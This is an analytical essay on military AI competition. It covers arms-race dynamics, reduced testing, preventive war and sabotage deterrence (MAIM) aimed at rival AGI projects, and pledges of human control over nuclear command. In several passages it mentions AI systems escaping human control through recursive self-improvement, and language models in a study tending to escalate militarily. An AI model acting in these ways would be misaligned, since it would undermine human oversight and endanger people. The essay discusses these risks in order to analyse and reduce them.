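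In Russia, the fear of falling behind is more explicit. Zatsepina links it to the Soviet ambition to "catch up and overtake" the United States, which helped to justify the Soviet nuclear build-up. Russian leaders say humans will stay in control of AI, but they also present Western military AI as a threat Russia has to match. In April 2025, Putin called for AI in automated military command systems and said it was important to master such technologies first, according to T2COM (2025), the US Army's training command. Bendett warns that the further behind Russia believes it is, the more risk it may accept in deploying AI.

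Hegseth's strategy fits the argument less well than its language suggests. He describes the United States as ahead of its adversaries and wants to extend the lead. He doesn't name China or Russia, and he attributes the race to "the accelerating pace of commercial AI innovation" in America's private sector. A country in the lead can also fear falling behind, and the strategy's classified annex may be more specific about rivals. But nothing in the public text indicates that any particular Chinese or Russian project alarmed the Pentagon.

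### Reaction or parallel investment

Two countries can expand their AI programmes at the same time because each wants a useful new technology, without either reacting to the other. If one programme caused another, the second should come later, its sponsors should mention the first, and its design should make sense as a response to the first.

The war in Ukraine meets these conditions. Ukraine usually introduces new drone technology first, and Russia then copies it and produces it on a larger scale. Both sides jam each other's drones, so both want AI that can guide a drone without a radio link to its operator. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, finds that Russia is moving step by step towards autonomous decisions, especially at the front. By August 2026, The Strategist had discussed combat between robots in *The autonomous arms race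 in the Russia–Ukraine war* (2026).

But the two armies are responding to threats they have seen. They can examine each other's wreckage, and each knows that the other is trying to destroy it. Zatsepina's argument is about rivals at peace who react to programmes they can't see.

The best candidate for an example of AI arms racing between the United States and China is Replicator, a Pentagon programme that began in 2023. It aimed to counter China by fielding large numbers of cheap, expendable drones, according to Defense One (2026). Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, presented it mainly as an answer to China's greater numbers of ships, missiles and people, so it was only partly a response to Chinese AI.

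The *PLA Daily* commentary on Iran shows a reaction in the opposite direction, citing American and Israeli use of AI as a reason for the PLA to move faster. But a newspaper commentary is not a military programme, and the PLA had already been seeking military AI for years.

Other investment seems to be driven at least partly by a country's own needs. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* finds that Chinese AI developers are competing along different lines from American ones because of industry constraints and government priorities. If they were only copying the United States, their efforts should look more alike. Bendett thinks Russian military investment follows both US and NATO priorities and Russia's needs in Ukraine, and he traces Russian military AI back decades.

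None of these peacetime cases shows the full arms-race loop, in which one state's AI programme leads a rival to expand its own and the first state then speeds up again in response. Secrecy could be hiding such a loop, but so far the peacetime evidence for it consists mostly of speeches.

### The dispute over the term "arms race"

In a 2015 open letter, AI and robotics researchers warned of a global AI arms race. Scharre, of the think tank CNAS, argued in 2021 that there wasn't one. AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and its largest benefits may come from economic growth. A country that adopts AI throughout its economy may become more powerful without building any weapons.

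Scharre's other objection is about spending. He used a definition by Michael Wallace, whose statistics on arms races and war caused so much dispute. Wallace defined an arms race as two or more rivals raising military spending abnormally fast at the same time, in response to each other. Spending normally grew by 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10 per cent, and sometimes by as much as 25. One estimate put American military research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of the defence budget. In a later interview with Rodriguez, Scharre put the share at roughly 1 per cent and described an "adoption competition" over which military can best absorb the technology.

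The Pentagon has since requested $1.5 trillion for the 2027 fiscal year, 42 per cent more than the year before, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026). The request included $54.6 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, Replicator's successor, which received $225.9 million in 2026. DefenseScoop (2026) calculated this as an increase of more than 24,000 per cent.

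That percentage is misleading because, as an official told Task & Purpose, the request combines drone spending from across the department under one heading. ExecutiveGov gives a fairer comparison, reporting that spending on drones and defences against them would triple. Many drones also contain little AI. One official defended the spending by citing what drones had done in Ukraine, and said the United States had to learn to use the same methods to protect its own forces.

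A 42 per cent increase is far above Wallace's threshold. But the money is for the whole military, with about 5 per cent for drones and counter-drone weapons, and Congress has to approve it. Above all, Wallace's definition requires a matching surge by a rival, which an American budget request can't establish.

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and found that scholars tend to agree with Scharre that AI competition as a whole isn't an arms race but could include one in military applications. Scharre thinks "security dilemma" is the right term for what states are doing, and that they could end up in something like the arms races biologists describe between predators and prey. If each military automates to react faster than the other, neither gains a lasting advantage, and both may lose control over how a war escalates.

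Scharre's criticism therefore leaves most of Zatsepina's argument intact, but it weakens the comparison with Cold War missile building, because most AI investment is private and would continue if the rivalry ended. Scharre also advised governments to avoid talk of an "AI arms race", a phrase Hegseth used in his 2026 strategy, because such talk could encourage others to cut corners.

### Profit, politics and slow armies

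Companies stand to gain from the idea of a race. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes the National Security Commission on AI, which was chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and included many industry insiders. In 2021 the commission warned about China's progress and called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI. According to Lawfare, American politicians and companies also use the race to argue for light regulation. Senator Ted Cruz has said that the way to beat China is to innovate faster, without burdening AI developers with rules.

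If profit is the real motive, American AI spending would grow even if China stopped its own. But profit and fear are hard to separate, because companies win contracts partly by persuading officials that China is catching up. China also can't tell whether the Pentagon bought a system because of lobbying or out of fear.

Military AI also tends to arrive late. Replicator had stalled by 2025, after criticism in Congress and without a permanent home or reliable funding. Also in 2025, a congressional watchdog told the Pentagon to develop a way to measure progress on its plan to connect sensors and commanders. Annett and Giordano report that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research, has said the department has historically used too little AI. Ruzic (2026), in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, likewise thinks that the American problem in military AI is institutional and that the technology is adequate.

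Domestic politics can evidently outweigh the race to stay ahead of China. In July 2026, the US Air Force told many of its biggest contractors to remove all Anthropic products from their weapons software by 1 September or risk losing their Pentagon business. Hegseth was publicly feuding with the company over the limits it had tried to put on military use of its models. Within a month, the contractors heard that they could ignore the order for now. But a government that cared only about the race would probably not have tried to ban some of the best American models.

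Slow adoption reduces the actual threat that each side's AI poses to the other. It may reduce their fear less, because rivals see announcements long before they learn whether the technology works. China's planners, for example, have to prepare for the possibility that the Pentagon will spend $54.6 billion effectively.

### If the rival really is aggressive

The argument so far assumes that the rivals would prefer to be left alone. If one of them wants to conquer its neighbours, restraint by the others could be a worse mistake than arming. Ukraine would have been foolish to limit its AI drones in the hope of calming Russia. Scharre accepts Glaser's point that arming can be rational even when the rival will respond, and that making a rival less secure can sometimes deter it.

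This is the strongest reason for the United States and its allies to keep investing in military AI. Russia has already invaded a neighbour. It is less certain that China would use force over Taiwan, but an American government that waits for proof may act too late.

But even a government with an aggressive rival can speed up the wrong things. Germany developed chemical weapons in the First World War partly because it feared French work on poison gas. Soldiers on both sides suffered, and neither army gained much. If AI leads both sides to automate decisions to fire, the result could be similar, even if only one side is aggressive. Scharre also argues that careful testing is a military strength in the long run, because a commander can rely on a weapon that works as intended.

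### Less testing without a lasting lead

Militaries have good reasons to test AI. They want weapons that obey orders, and they usually design equipment for harsher conditions than civilian companies do. But they are used to accidents, which caused nearly a third of the deaths of American service members between 2006 and 2020. A commander who fears falling behind may decide that a few more accidents are acceptable.

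The V-22 Osprey, an aircraft with tilting rotors, shows the danger of rushing a programme. Its developers planned 103 tests of a dangerous airflow condition but carried out only 33. In April 2000, that condition caused a crash that killed 19 people. The programme's manager blamed a funding deadline, but a race with a rival would put the same pressure on schedules.

Bureaucracies that are slow to adopt a technology can still rush parts of the process. The F-35 fighter took 25 years to reach its first operational deployment, yet it went into production before its first test flight. Similarly, an army could take a decade to adopt AI and still skip the tests in the final year.

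An invented example shows why states might shorten testing even if none of them gets ahead. Two rival states are about to field similar AI systems. A system has a 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster if it is tested for a year, and a 10 per cent chance if it is tested for only three months. A disaster lowers each state's score by 100, whichever system fails, because it could start a war. Fielding first adds 15 to a state's score, and fielding second subtracts 15. The table gives one state's expected score.

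| | Rival tests for a year | Rival tests for three months |
|---|---|---|
| **State tests for a year** | −4 | −27 |
| **State tests for three months** | 3 | −20 |

Whatever the rival does, the state scores 7 points more by cutting its testing to three months. The rival is in the same position and does the same. They field their systems at the same time, so neither has a lead, and both score −20 instead of the −4 they would have scored if neither had cut its testing.

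Hatz describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can increase the danger, because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner. The same can happen in the example. If fielding first is worth only 7 and fielding second is worth minus 7, a shorter test isn't worth the extra risk, so both states test for a year and the chance of a disaster is about 4 per cent. Suppose researchers then halve the risk for every length of testing. A three-month test now adds only 4 points of risk instead of 8, so both states switch to it, and the chance of a disaster rises to about 10 per cent.

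Stafford and colleagues also found that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous. If one state were several years ahead, skipping nine months of tests wouldn't change who was first, so neither side would have this reason to hurry.

Hegseth's strategy is direct evidence that a government can make this trade. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which Lawfare takes to mean alignment between humans and AI. He told officials to remove obstacles in areas including testing and certification, and set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law. Hegseth didn't tell anyone to skip tests, and the board might only remove pointless paperwork. But testers will struggle to examine a new model for unusual failures if it has to be in military use within 30 days of release.

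In 2020 and 2021, the same department adopted ethical principles for AI and began building a framework for testing it. A change of government explains part of the difference, but Hegseth gave the race itself as his reason for accepting more risk.

### From software to warheads

An AI race can lead to a nuclear arms race if a state fears that a rival's software will find the state's missiles. The number of launchers the state adds depends heavily on how vulnerable it already feels.

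In the earlier example, a state wants 50 launchers to survive and expects to lose every one that the attacker finds. If a rumour of better American software raises its estimate of the share the attacker can find from 50 to 55 per cent, it needs 11 more launchers, but if the rumour raises the estimate from 90 to 95 per cent, it needs 500 more. A rival that wants to be able to aim two warheads at each launcher would then need another 1,000 warheads. With New START gone, no treaty prevents the United States or Russia from deploying them.

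The state can also respond more cheaply by digging tunnels, building decoys or moving warheads to submarines, none of which requires a larger arsenal. These measures would alarm a rival less, though some take years.

There is little evidence that any of this has happened. Zatsepina connects AI with China's nuclear expansion and the end of arms control, but gives no example of a government that added warheads because of AI. CSIS found Chinese worries about American non-nuclear weapons, which are consistent with the argument because better tracking would make those weapons more dangerous. But American missile defences and the size of the American arsenal could explain much of China's build-up without AI.

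Zatsepina also suggests that AI advisers might themselves recommend larger arsenals. A program trained on Cold War history could learn that nuclear powers need equal numbers of weapons and interpret a rival's compliance with a treaty as weakness. The language models that Rivera and colleagues tested did tend to build up their forces, but no government is known to let one plan its arsenal.

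## Whether an expected AI lead creates pressure to attack first

A government that expects to lose an AI race could also launch a preventive attack to stop its rival. Schelling's reciprocal fear concerns pre-emption, but a preventive attack can make sense even to a government that expects no attack this year.

Writers on AI often do not distinguish between preemption and prevention. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, warns of a "preemptive war" in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), but he means military action to keep another state from getting a dangerous AI capability, which is prevention.

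### Why a promise of restraint may not be enough

War is destructive, so two states that can foresee its likely result should both prefer a bargain. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why they may fail to reach one when one of them is getting stronger. The rising state can promise to be generous later, but once it is strong it will have no reason to keep the promise. Political scientists call this the commitment problem. Powell argued in 2006 that it leads to war when the shift in power is large and rapid.

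Suppose two states are dividing a prize worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. If they fight today, the winner takes both. One state is declining, and would win a war today with probability 0.6 but a war tomorrow with probability 0.1. Either war would reduce its payoff by 0.05.

```
War today:           0.6 × 2 − 0.05     = 1.15
Best peaceful deal:  1 + (0.1 − 0.05)   = 1.05
```

In the peaceful deal, the rising state gives up all of today's prize but will hand over only 0.05 tomorrow, because the declining state could get no more than that by fighting then. The declining state therefore attacks today.

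Both states could do better than by fighting. If war also reduces the rising state's payoff by 0.05, that state can expect only 0.75 from fighting today. It would be willing to promise to hand over 0.2 tomorrow, which would leave it with 0.8 and the declining state with 1.2. But both states know that it will break the promise when the time comes.

Small changes to the example can remove the reason to attack:

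| | War today | Best peaceful deal | Declining state's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 1.15 | 1.05 | Attack |
| War costs 0.5 | 0.70 | 1.00 | Wait |
| Chance of winning tomorrow is 0.3 | 1.15 | 1.25 | Wait |
| Even odds that the balance of power never shifts | 1.15 | 1.30 | Wait |

When the losses from war are 0.5, the declining state prefers to wait even if it expects nothing tomorrow. In this example, any losses above 0.2 are enough to make it wait, and nuclear retaliation would cause far greater losses than that. When the shift in power is uncertain, the state attacks only if it thinks the shift is more than 80 per cent likely.

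A state can also improve its own future prospects. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should become more resilient and prepare ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled forces, however the AI race turns out.

In the example, getting nothing is the worst result, but a government might fear conquest. Suppose the declining state would lose 20 from nuclear war, and a further amount if its rival came to dominate it, either because the state declined peacefully or because the rival won the war. It would attack only if it put the loss from domination above 33. Its leaders would have to think domination much worse than nuclear war, partly because they might attack and still lose.

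### Whether a lead would be decisive, lasting and visible

AI creates this problem only if a lead would shift power sharply. People who expect such a shift usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would match the most competent humans at nearly every cognitive task, or superintelligence, which would far surpass them. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, think preventive war is especially plausible if the leading state can't credibly commit not to use AGI for domination. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, doubt that any such commitment would work. They write that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

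The shift might also be fast. Brundage points out that the superpowers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and build contacts between their militaries, whereas the balance in AI could change within weeks or months. Generous and colleagues think that a lead of several months might bring a massive advantage and provoke strikes on AI infrastructure. They add that nobody knows where states would draw their red lines.

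But a lead in AI may not be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that AI may improve in many small steps, in which case a state at level 30 might dominate a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. They also cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who studied earlier general-purpose technologies and think it unlikely that a state could quickly turn AI into military dominance. Military strength would still depend largely on having many drones and other important weapons, which take time to manufacture.

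Fearon himself argues that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome the countermeasures that protect nuclear forces, according to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026). Launchers in tunnels and submarines in the open ocean are hard to find, which is consistent with his argument.

A lead may also not last, because a rival can steal a model or train its own on the leader's outputs. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum report that AI companies were generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level scale of security, and only the top level would keep out a determined, well-resourced state. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford doubts that one country could get far enough ahead, because the United States and China were probably only months apart.

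Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a short lead could suddenly become a long one. If AI systems did all the research needed to design their successors, the leading country might reach superintelligence before its rivals could catch up. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this is possible but think it would make the leader more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no state would have the advantage.

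A decisive but brief lead is dangerous in another way, because the leader has a reason to use it before it runs out. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash consider both motives for war: securing the advantages of AGI and denying them to a rival.

The declining state must also see the lead coming. Brundage thinks governments can roughly estimate each other's computing power, because large data centres need many specialised chips and a lot of electricity. It is harder to find out who is using the computers and for what, and a better algorithm can get more out of the same chips. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) makes a similar objection to plans that rely on watching a rival's progress.

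Michael Mazarr of RAND argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that intelligence about a rival's AI progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify a war, partly because there is no obvious point at which to attack. This is reassuring only if leaders know how poor their intelligence is. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 largely because of intelligence about weapons programmes that turned out not to exist.

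Rendall and colleagues think that a state that races to superintelligence runs three risks: a rival may overtake it, the race may trigger a war, and humans may lose control of the AI. They give several reasons to doubt that the war would be preventive. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and an attack might not eliminate the rival's programme. The United States and China, the two leading countries, both have nuclear weapons, and it is hard to imagine either going to war over research that looks harmless.

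But they also recall that the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and they think a government might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly improving itself very quickly. A race could also make a crisis over Taiwan more dangerous, because Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. They find the effects of superintelligence on international relations very hard to predict.

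The doubt about leaders' imagination may be the first to fade. Rendall and colleagues themselves quote Trump: "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A president can believe that without expecting superintelligence, but a Chinese official who took the slogan literally would have reason to worry about losing.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

A government unwilling to start a war over a rival's AI might still damage the computers that run it. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to do this and want to turn it into a system of deterrence. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They argue that states will be less inclined to seek dominance through superintelligence if they expect rivals to sabotage every attempt.

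"Superintelligence Strategy" describes increasingly severe measures a state could take to stop a rival's AI projects. The state would begin by spying on the projects and could then sabotage them covertly, for example by tampering with a training run. Next, it could openly launch cyberattacks on the power or cooling of data centres, and then attack the data centres physically. In extreme circumstances, it might threaten targets unrelated to AI.

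Under MAIM, a state would disrupt a project because it looked threatening, without waiting for its owner to attack anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja stress that this differs from nuclear deterrence, which relies on retaliation. The clearest red line they propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation without human help.

They think such projects are easy to disrupt. The most advanced AI needs data centres so large and hot that developers can't easily put them underground, security at most companies is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

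Mazarr disagrees about the physical attacks, arguing that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. An attacker might not need to hit hundreds if most of the AI work happened at a few sites, but it would have to know which ones.

Cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a rival's AI project. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that such attacks have rarely done severe and well-targeted damage, even during wars between countries with strong cyber forces. AI could also help defenders find and fix flaws in their software. If cyberattacks and covert sabotage stopped working, missiles would be the only threat left, and a state might fire them at a data centre because it wrongly believed that a secret project was inside.

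David Abecassis, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, worries that a recursion could finish within days or weeks, before anyone had time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that it would take months to years in most projections, and that states could agree on earlier red lines if it turned out to be faster.

Another objection is that the threat may not deter. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Mazarr point out that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having a rival destroy it, so it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even then, because the state would have to spend money on protection and might choose less alarming research methods. That is a more modest benefit than preventing bids for superintelligence.

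Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect MAIM to slow AI development but not to stop it permanently, even if sabotage succeeds, because better chips and algorithms will eventually allow developers to advance without giant data centres. They think the delay could still be valuable, and they leave open whether MAIM or an unrestrained race would carry the greater risk of nuclear escalation.

The two-period example gives a rough idea of how much risk of nuclear war a state should accept. Sabotage that kept its chance of winning at 0.6 would raise its expected payoff tomorrow from 0.05 to 0.55. If the sabotage has an even chance of working, the expected gain is 0.25. With the loss from a nuclear war set at 20, the state should accept at most a 1.25 per cent chance of starting one. A covert cyberattack might stay below that limit, but a missile strike on a nuclear power probably wouldn't.

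If the state expects domination by its rival to leave it worse off by another 10, however, the limit rises to about 26 per cent. Much of the disagreement about sabotage is therefore about how bad losing the race would be.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that many of these dangers come from the race itself and would exist without MAIM. They are right that governments don't need a doctrine to sabotage each other. They also think Russia, with its weak AI industry, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. In that case, making AI companies harder to hack would remove a milder option and could increase the pressure for war.

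### An AI race compared with a nuclear standoff

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues formally that fear of a catastrophe might restrain nuclear powers but fail to restrain states racing to AGI. Tan uses "preemption" as economists do, to mean deploying a technology before a competitor, and the AI race in the model involves no attacks.

For the nuclear standoff, let V be the value of a successful first strike, π the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, D the cost of disaster if it doesn't, and I the cost of striking in either case. A state that waits stays at peace, which counts as 0. Striking first is worthwhile only if V is above this threshold:

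```
V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π
```

If I is 10 and D is 1,000, the threshold is 1,020 when π is 0.5 but about 122 when π is 0.9. An AI that greatly improved the chance that a disarming strike would succeed would therefore make much smaller prizes worth striking for. The threshold rises without limit as secure second-strike forces push π towards 0.

In the AGI race, π is the chance that the AI works as its makers intend. If it does, the first state to deploy it takes everything. If it doesn't, both states suffer a disaster, D. Tan assumes that if one state waits, its rival will deploy an equally risky AI, so waiting offers no protection from the disaster. D therefore affects both choices equally and cancels out, leaving a threshold of I/π.

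| π | Prize that justifies a nuclear first strike | Prize that leads a state to deploy AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1,020 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 122 | 11 |

With π at 0.5, deploying AGI has a positive expected value only if the prize is above 1,020. But a state in the race will deploy for any prize above 20, because letting its rival deploy would be even worse. Tan calls the range between the two figures the "suicide region". A larger D widens this region because it raises the prize needed to justify the risk without changing the racers' behaviour.

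This result depends heavily on the certainty that the rival will deploy. If r is the chance that it will do so when the state waits, the threshold becomes:

```
V* = (I + (1 − r)(1 − π)D) / π
```

With π at 0.5, a 10 per cent chance that the rival will hold back raises the threshold from 20 to 120, and a 50 per cent chance raises it to 520. Fear of disaster restrains a state as soon as waiting might avoid the disaster. The nuclear formula has the opposite weakness, because it assumes that waiting is safe, which a leader in a severe crisis may not believe.

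Tan accepts that states may behave differently before a race begins. He cites a RAND study by Lisa Abraham, Joshua Kavner and Alvin Moon, in which both sides can hold back if the harm from an AI that does not act as humans intend outweighs the advantage of going first. His own model starts once the race is under way and each side assumes the other is accelerating.

The race gets worse when a state thinks its own AI is safer than its rival's. Suppose it gives its own AI a 0.9 chance of working as intended and its rival's only 0.8. With the same I and D, it would deploy first even if the prize were worth nothing, because it thinks its own AI is less likely to cause a disaster. The same belief also gives it a motive for sabotage, which Tan leaves out of his model. If the state could stop the rival's AI and then hold back its own, it would avoid an expected loss of 200.

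Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simpler game to argue against racing. In the usual argument for racing, each state scores 3 if both hold back and 2 if both race. A state that races alone scores 4 and its rival scores 0, so racing is better whatever the rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum lower the 4 to 3 because a lead may not be decisive, and the 2 to 1 because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely.

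Even with their figures, racing never scores worse than holding back. If its rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether or not it races. If its rival races, it gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Their case therefore also depends on their claim that restraint by one state makes the other less likely to race. If the rival would race with probability 0.9 in response to racing but 0.5 in response to restraint, holding back scores 1.5 on average and racing 1.2. They warn against reading much into the numbers, and they don't say what a state should do if its rival is certain to race.

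### How states have treated rising rivals

Preventive war has some precedents, such as in 1914, when German generals argued for fighting before Russia completed a military expansion due in 1917. But governments have often let a rival grow stronger. Britain did not fight to stop the rise of the United States, and the United States traded with China for decades while China's economy and armed forces grew.

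Hendrycks and colleagues mention that the United States considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. In 1963, President Kennedy had the diplomat Averell Harriman find out whether Khrushchev would act against the programme or accept American action. Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study concluded that a small Chinese arsenal would not greatly change the balance of power and that bombing the programme would probably only delay it. American officials also weren't sure they had located all the important sites. In September 1964, President Johnson's senior advisers decided against an unprovoked attack, and China tested its first bomb the following month.

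Similar doubts apply to attacking an AI programme. The AI advantage might not be decisive, the attacker might miss part of the programme, and the rival could rebuild.

Israel made the opposite decision about Iraq, and on 7 June 1981 its aircraft destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad without losing a plane. But Iraq then pursued a larger, more secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb, which lasted until the 1991 Gulf War. Israel's 2007 strike on a reactor in Syria was more successful, since Syria never rebuilt it.

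Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison supports their view that states will attack a technology they fear, but it gives less reason to expect stability. Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, damaged about a thousand of Iran's centrifuges around 2010. It didn't start a war, but Iran replaced the machines. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites. American estimates of the resulting delay ranged from a few months to about two years, and the two countries went to war with Iran again eight months later.

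Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate, and states have been much more careful with rivals that had them. In 1969, a Soviet diplomat asked an American official how Washington would react to an attack on China's nuclear sites, but the Soviet Union never carried one out. The United States considered bombing a North Korean reactor in 1994 but negotiated instead. North Korea tested a bomb in 2006 and has since built an arsenal, and the United States has not attacked.

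Nuclear weapons don't rule out every conventional attack. In 2025, India struck Pakistani bases that probably had nuclear roles, and the conflict stayed conventional. But India was not trying to prevent a permanent shift in power, and Pakistan did not have to fear losing the chance of one. Judging by this record, covert sabotage between the United States and China seems much more likely than open war over AI, and a weaker country without nuclear weapons would be in more danger of air strikes on its data centres.

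The historical cases are an imperfect guide because most shifts in power took years or decades. An AI lead that became decisive within months would give governments less time to adjust and more reason to act quickly. The nearest precedent may be the American nuclear monopoly after 1945, which was sudden and visible. The United States didn't use it for a preventive war against the Soviet Union. Soviet spies stole the design of the American plutonium bomb, and Soviet scientists tested a close copy in 1949. The following year, the American policy paper NSC 68 considered preventive war and rejected it.

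## Whether reassurance and agreements can reduce the incentives

Reassurance should calm a government that arms or plans an early launch out of fear, but it may encourage one seeking conquest. Even an ambitious government gains nothing from a nuclear war started by a false alarm, so it may accept measures to prevent accidents even if it rejects limits on its power.

To reassure a rival, a government has to do something that an aggressive government would be reluctant to do. Suppose American planners see an even chance that China only wants security. If every security-minded government would make a certain promise, and 95 per cent of aggressive ones would too, the promise raises the planners' estimate from 50 to 51 per cent. Now suppose China instead scraps some missiles that are useful mainly in a first strike, which 60 per cent of security-minded governments would do but only 10 per cent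 of aggressive ones. The estimate rises from 50 to 86 per cent. These figures are invented, but they show why a promise does little to reduce fear when an aggressive government would be almost as likely to make it.

### Pledges of human control

A promise to keep people in charge of nuclear weapons is cheap, because hardly any leader wants to leave the decision to a machine. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, calls the Biden–Xi statement of November 2024 "low-hanging fruit" for this reason. Christopher Ford oversaw arms-control policy at the State Department in 2020. The pledges that governments have made so far differ in how much they cover:

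| Date | Governments | What people are to control |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | United States, Britain, France | All actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| November 2024 | United States, China | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| November 2026 | United States, China (as a US official described it) | Major military actions of any kind |

The 2022 wording is the broadest on nuclear weapons because "informing" a decision should cover early warning and intelligence analysis. But each government decides for itself which actions are critical, and a later American president can drop the policy.

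Russia has made no comparable public pledge. Ford believes Russia still operates the Soviet-built Perimeter system. In some accounts, an officer makes the system's final decision. If so, even Perimeter might satisfy a narrow promise of human control.

*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025) is the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI in nuclear command. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of entire command, control and communications systems, including any AI in them, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies explaining how they would ensure this. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against the resolution. RSIS (2026), a school of international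 studies in Singapore, reports that all the nuclear-weapon states opposed it or abstained, so China must have abstained.

Britain and France had already promised much of what the resolution demanded, so their votes against it don't show that they want machines to launch missiles. They were unwilling to let the Assembly tell them how to run their command systems. The United States also opposed a broader resolution on military AI, which passed by 167 votes to 5. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, the American delegation said the broader resolution could lead to "a global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

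CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that in November 2026, negotiators on autonomous weapons left open whether any future rules would be legally binding, after opposition from the United States, Russia and other big arms producers. In early December, the 75 parties to the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control of those weapons, but the nuclear powers did not attend, according to the Mexican newspaper Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares* (2026).

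### Warning and advice

A president could keep all of these pledges and still launch nuclear weapons because of a software error. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) argues that nobody has worked out what human control means when leaders depend on AI-written assessments, or have so little time that they need AI to keep up.

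This kind of dependence may not be far off. In March 2026, the head of US Strategic Command said that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to its mission, where they help interpret large amounts of data. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026), a speech by its director, Daryl Kimball, quotes the remark as evidence of danger. The commander did not say that AI judges whether an attack is under way, but the Biden–Xi statement would not rule out that use.

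Conventional targeting shows how human approval can become a formality. Ford cites reports that an operator using Project Maven could approve up to 80 targets an hour, or one every 45 seconds, compared with 30 an hour without it. Ford can't tell from outside whether operators approve targets blindly or have become much better at the job.

A ban on AI advice would also deny leaders help when they have little time to decide. Ford thinks that a US president facing a warning of attack would have to choose from a few prepared plans, with only minutes to ask for changes. AI could quickly work out an alternative that spared certain targets and estimate how many civilians that plan would kill. He argues that AI advice should be compared with this rushed procedure, since a president would never have days to consult many experts. But AI could also make a limited first use look more manageable than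 it is, so its effect on stability would depend on how well it was tested and what leaders asked it to do.

Ford sees some logic in fully autonomous nuclear targeting after an all-out war has begun, when the only aim is to destroy the enemy's remaining weapons quickly. This would break the Biden–Xi pledge, but he doubts leaders would give the pledge high priority by then.

### What the United States and China agreed in 2026

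In September 2026, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York before a summit between Trump and Xi. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan, 2026) reports that American officials proposed a channel for the two governments to notify each other of AI incidents that affect national security. After the summit, both governments said they would set up such a channel and hold a dialogue on AI in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

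The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes him as saying, more narrowly, that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Many warships have guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, which the broader version would forbid but the narrower one probably wouldn't. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

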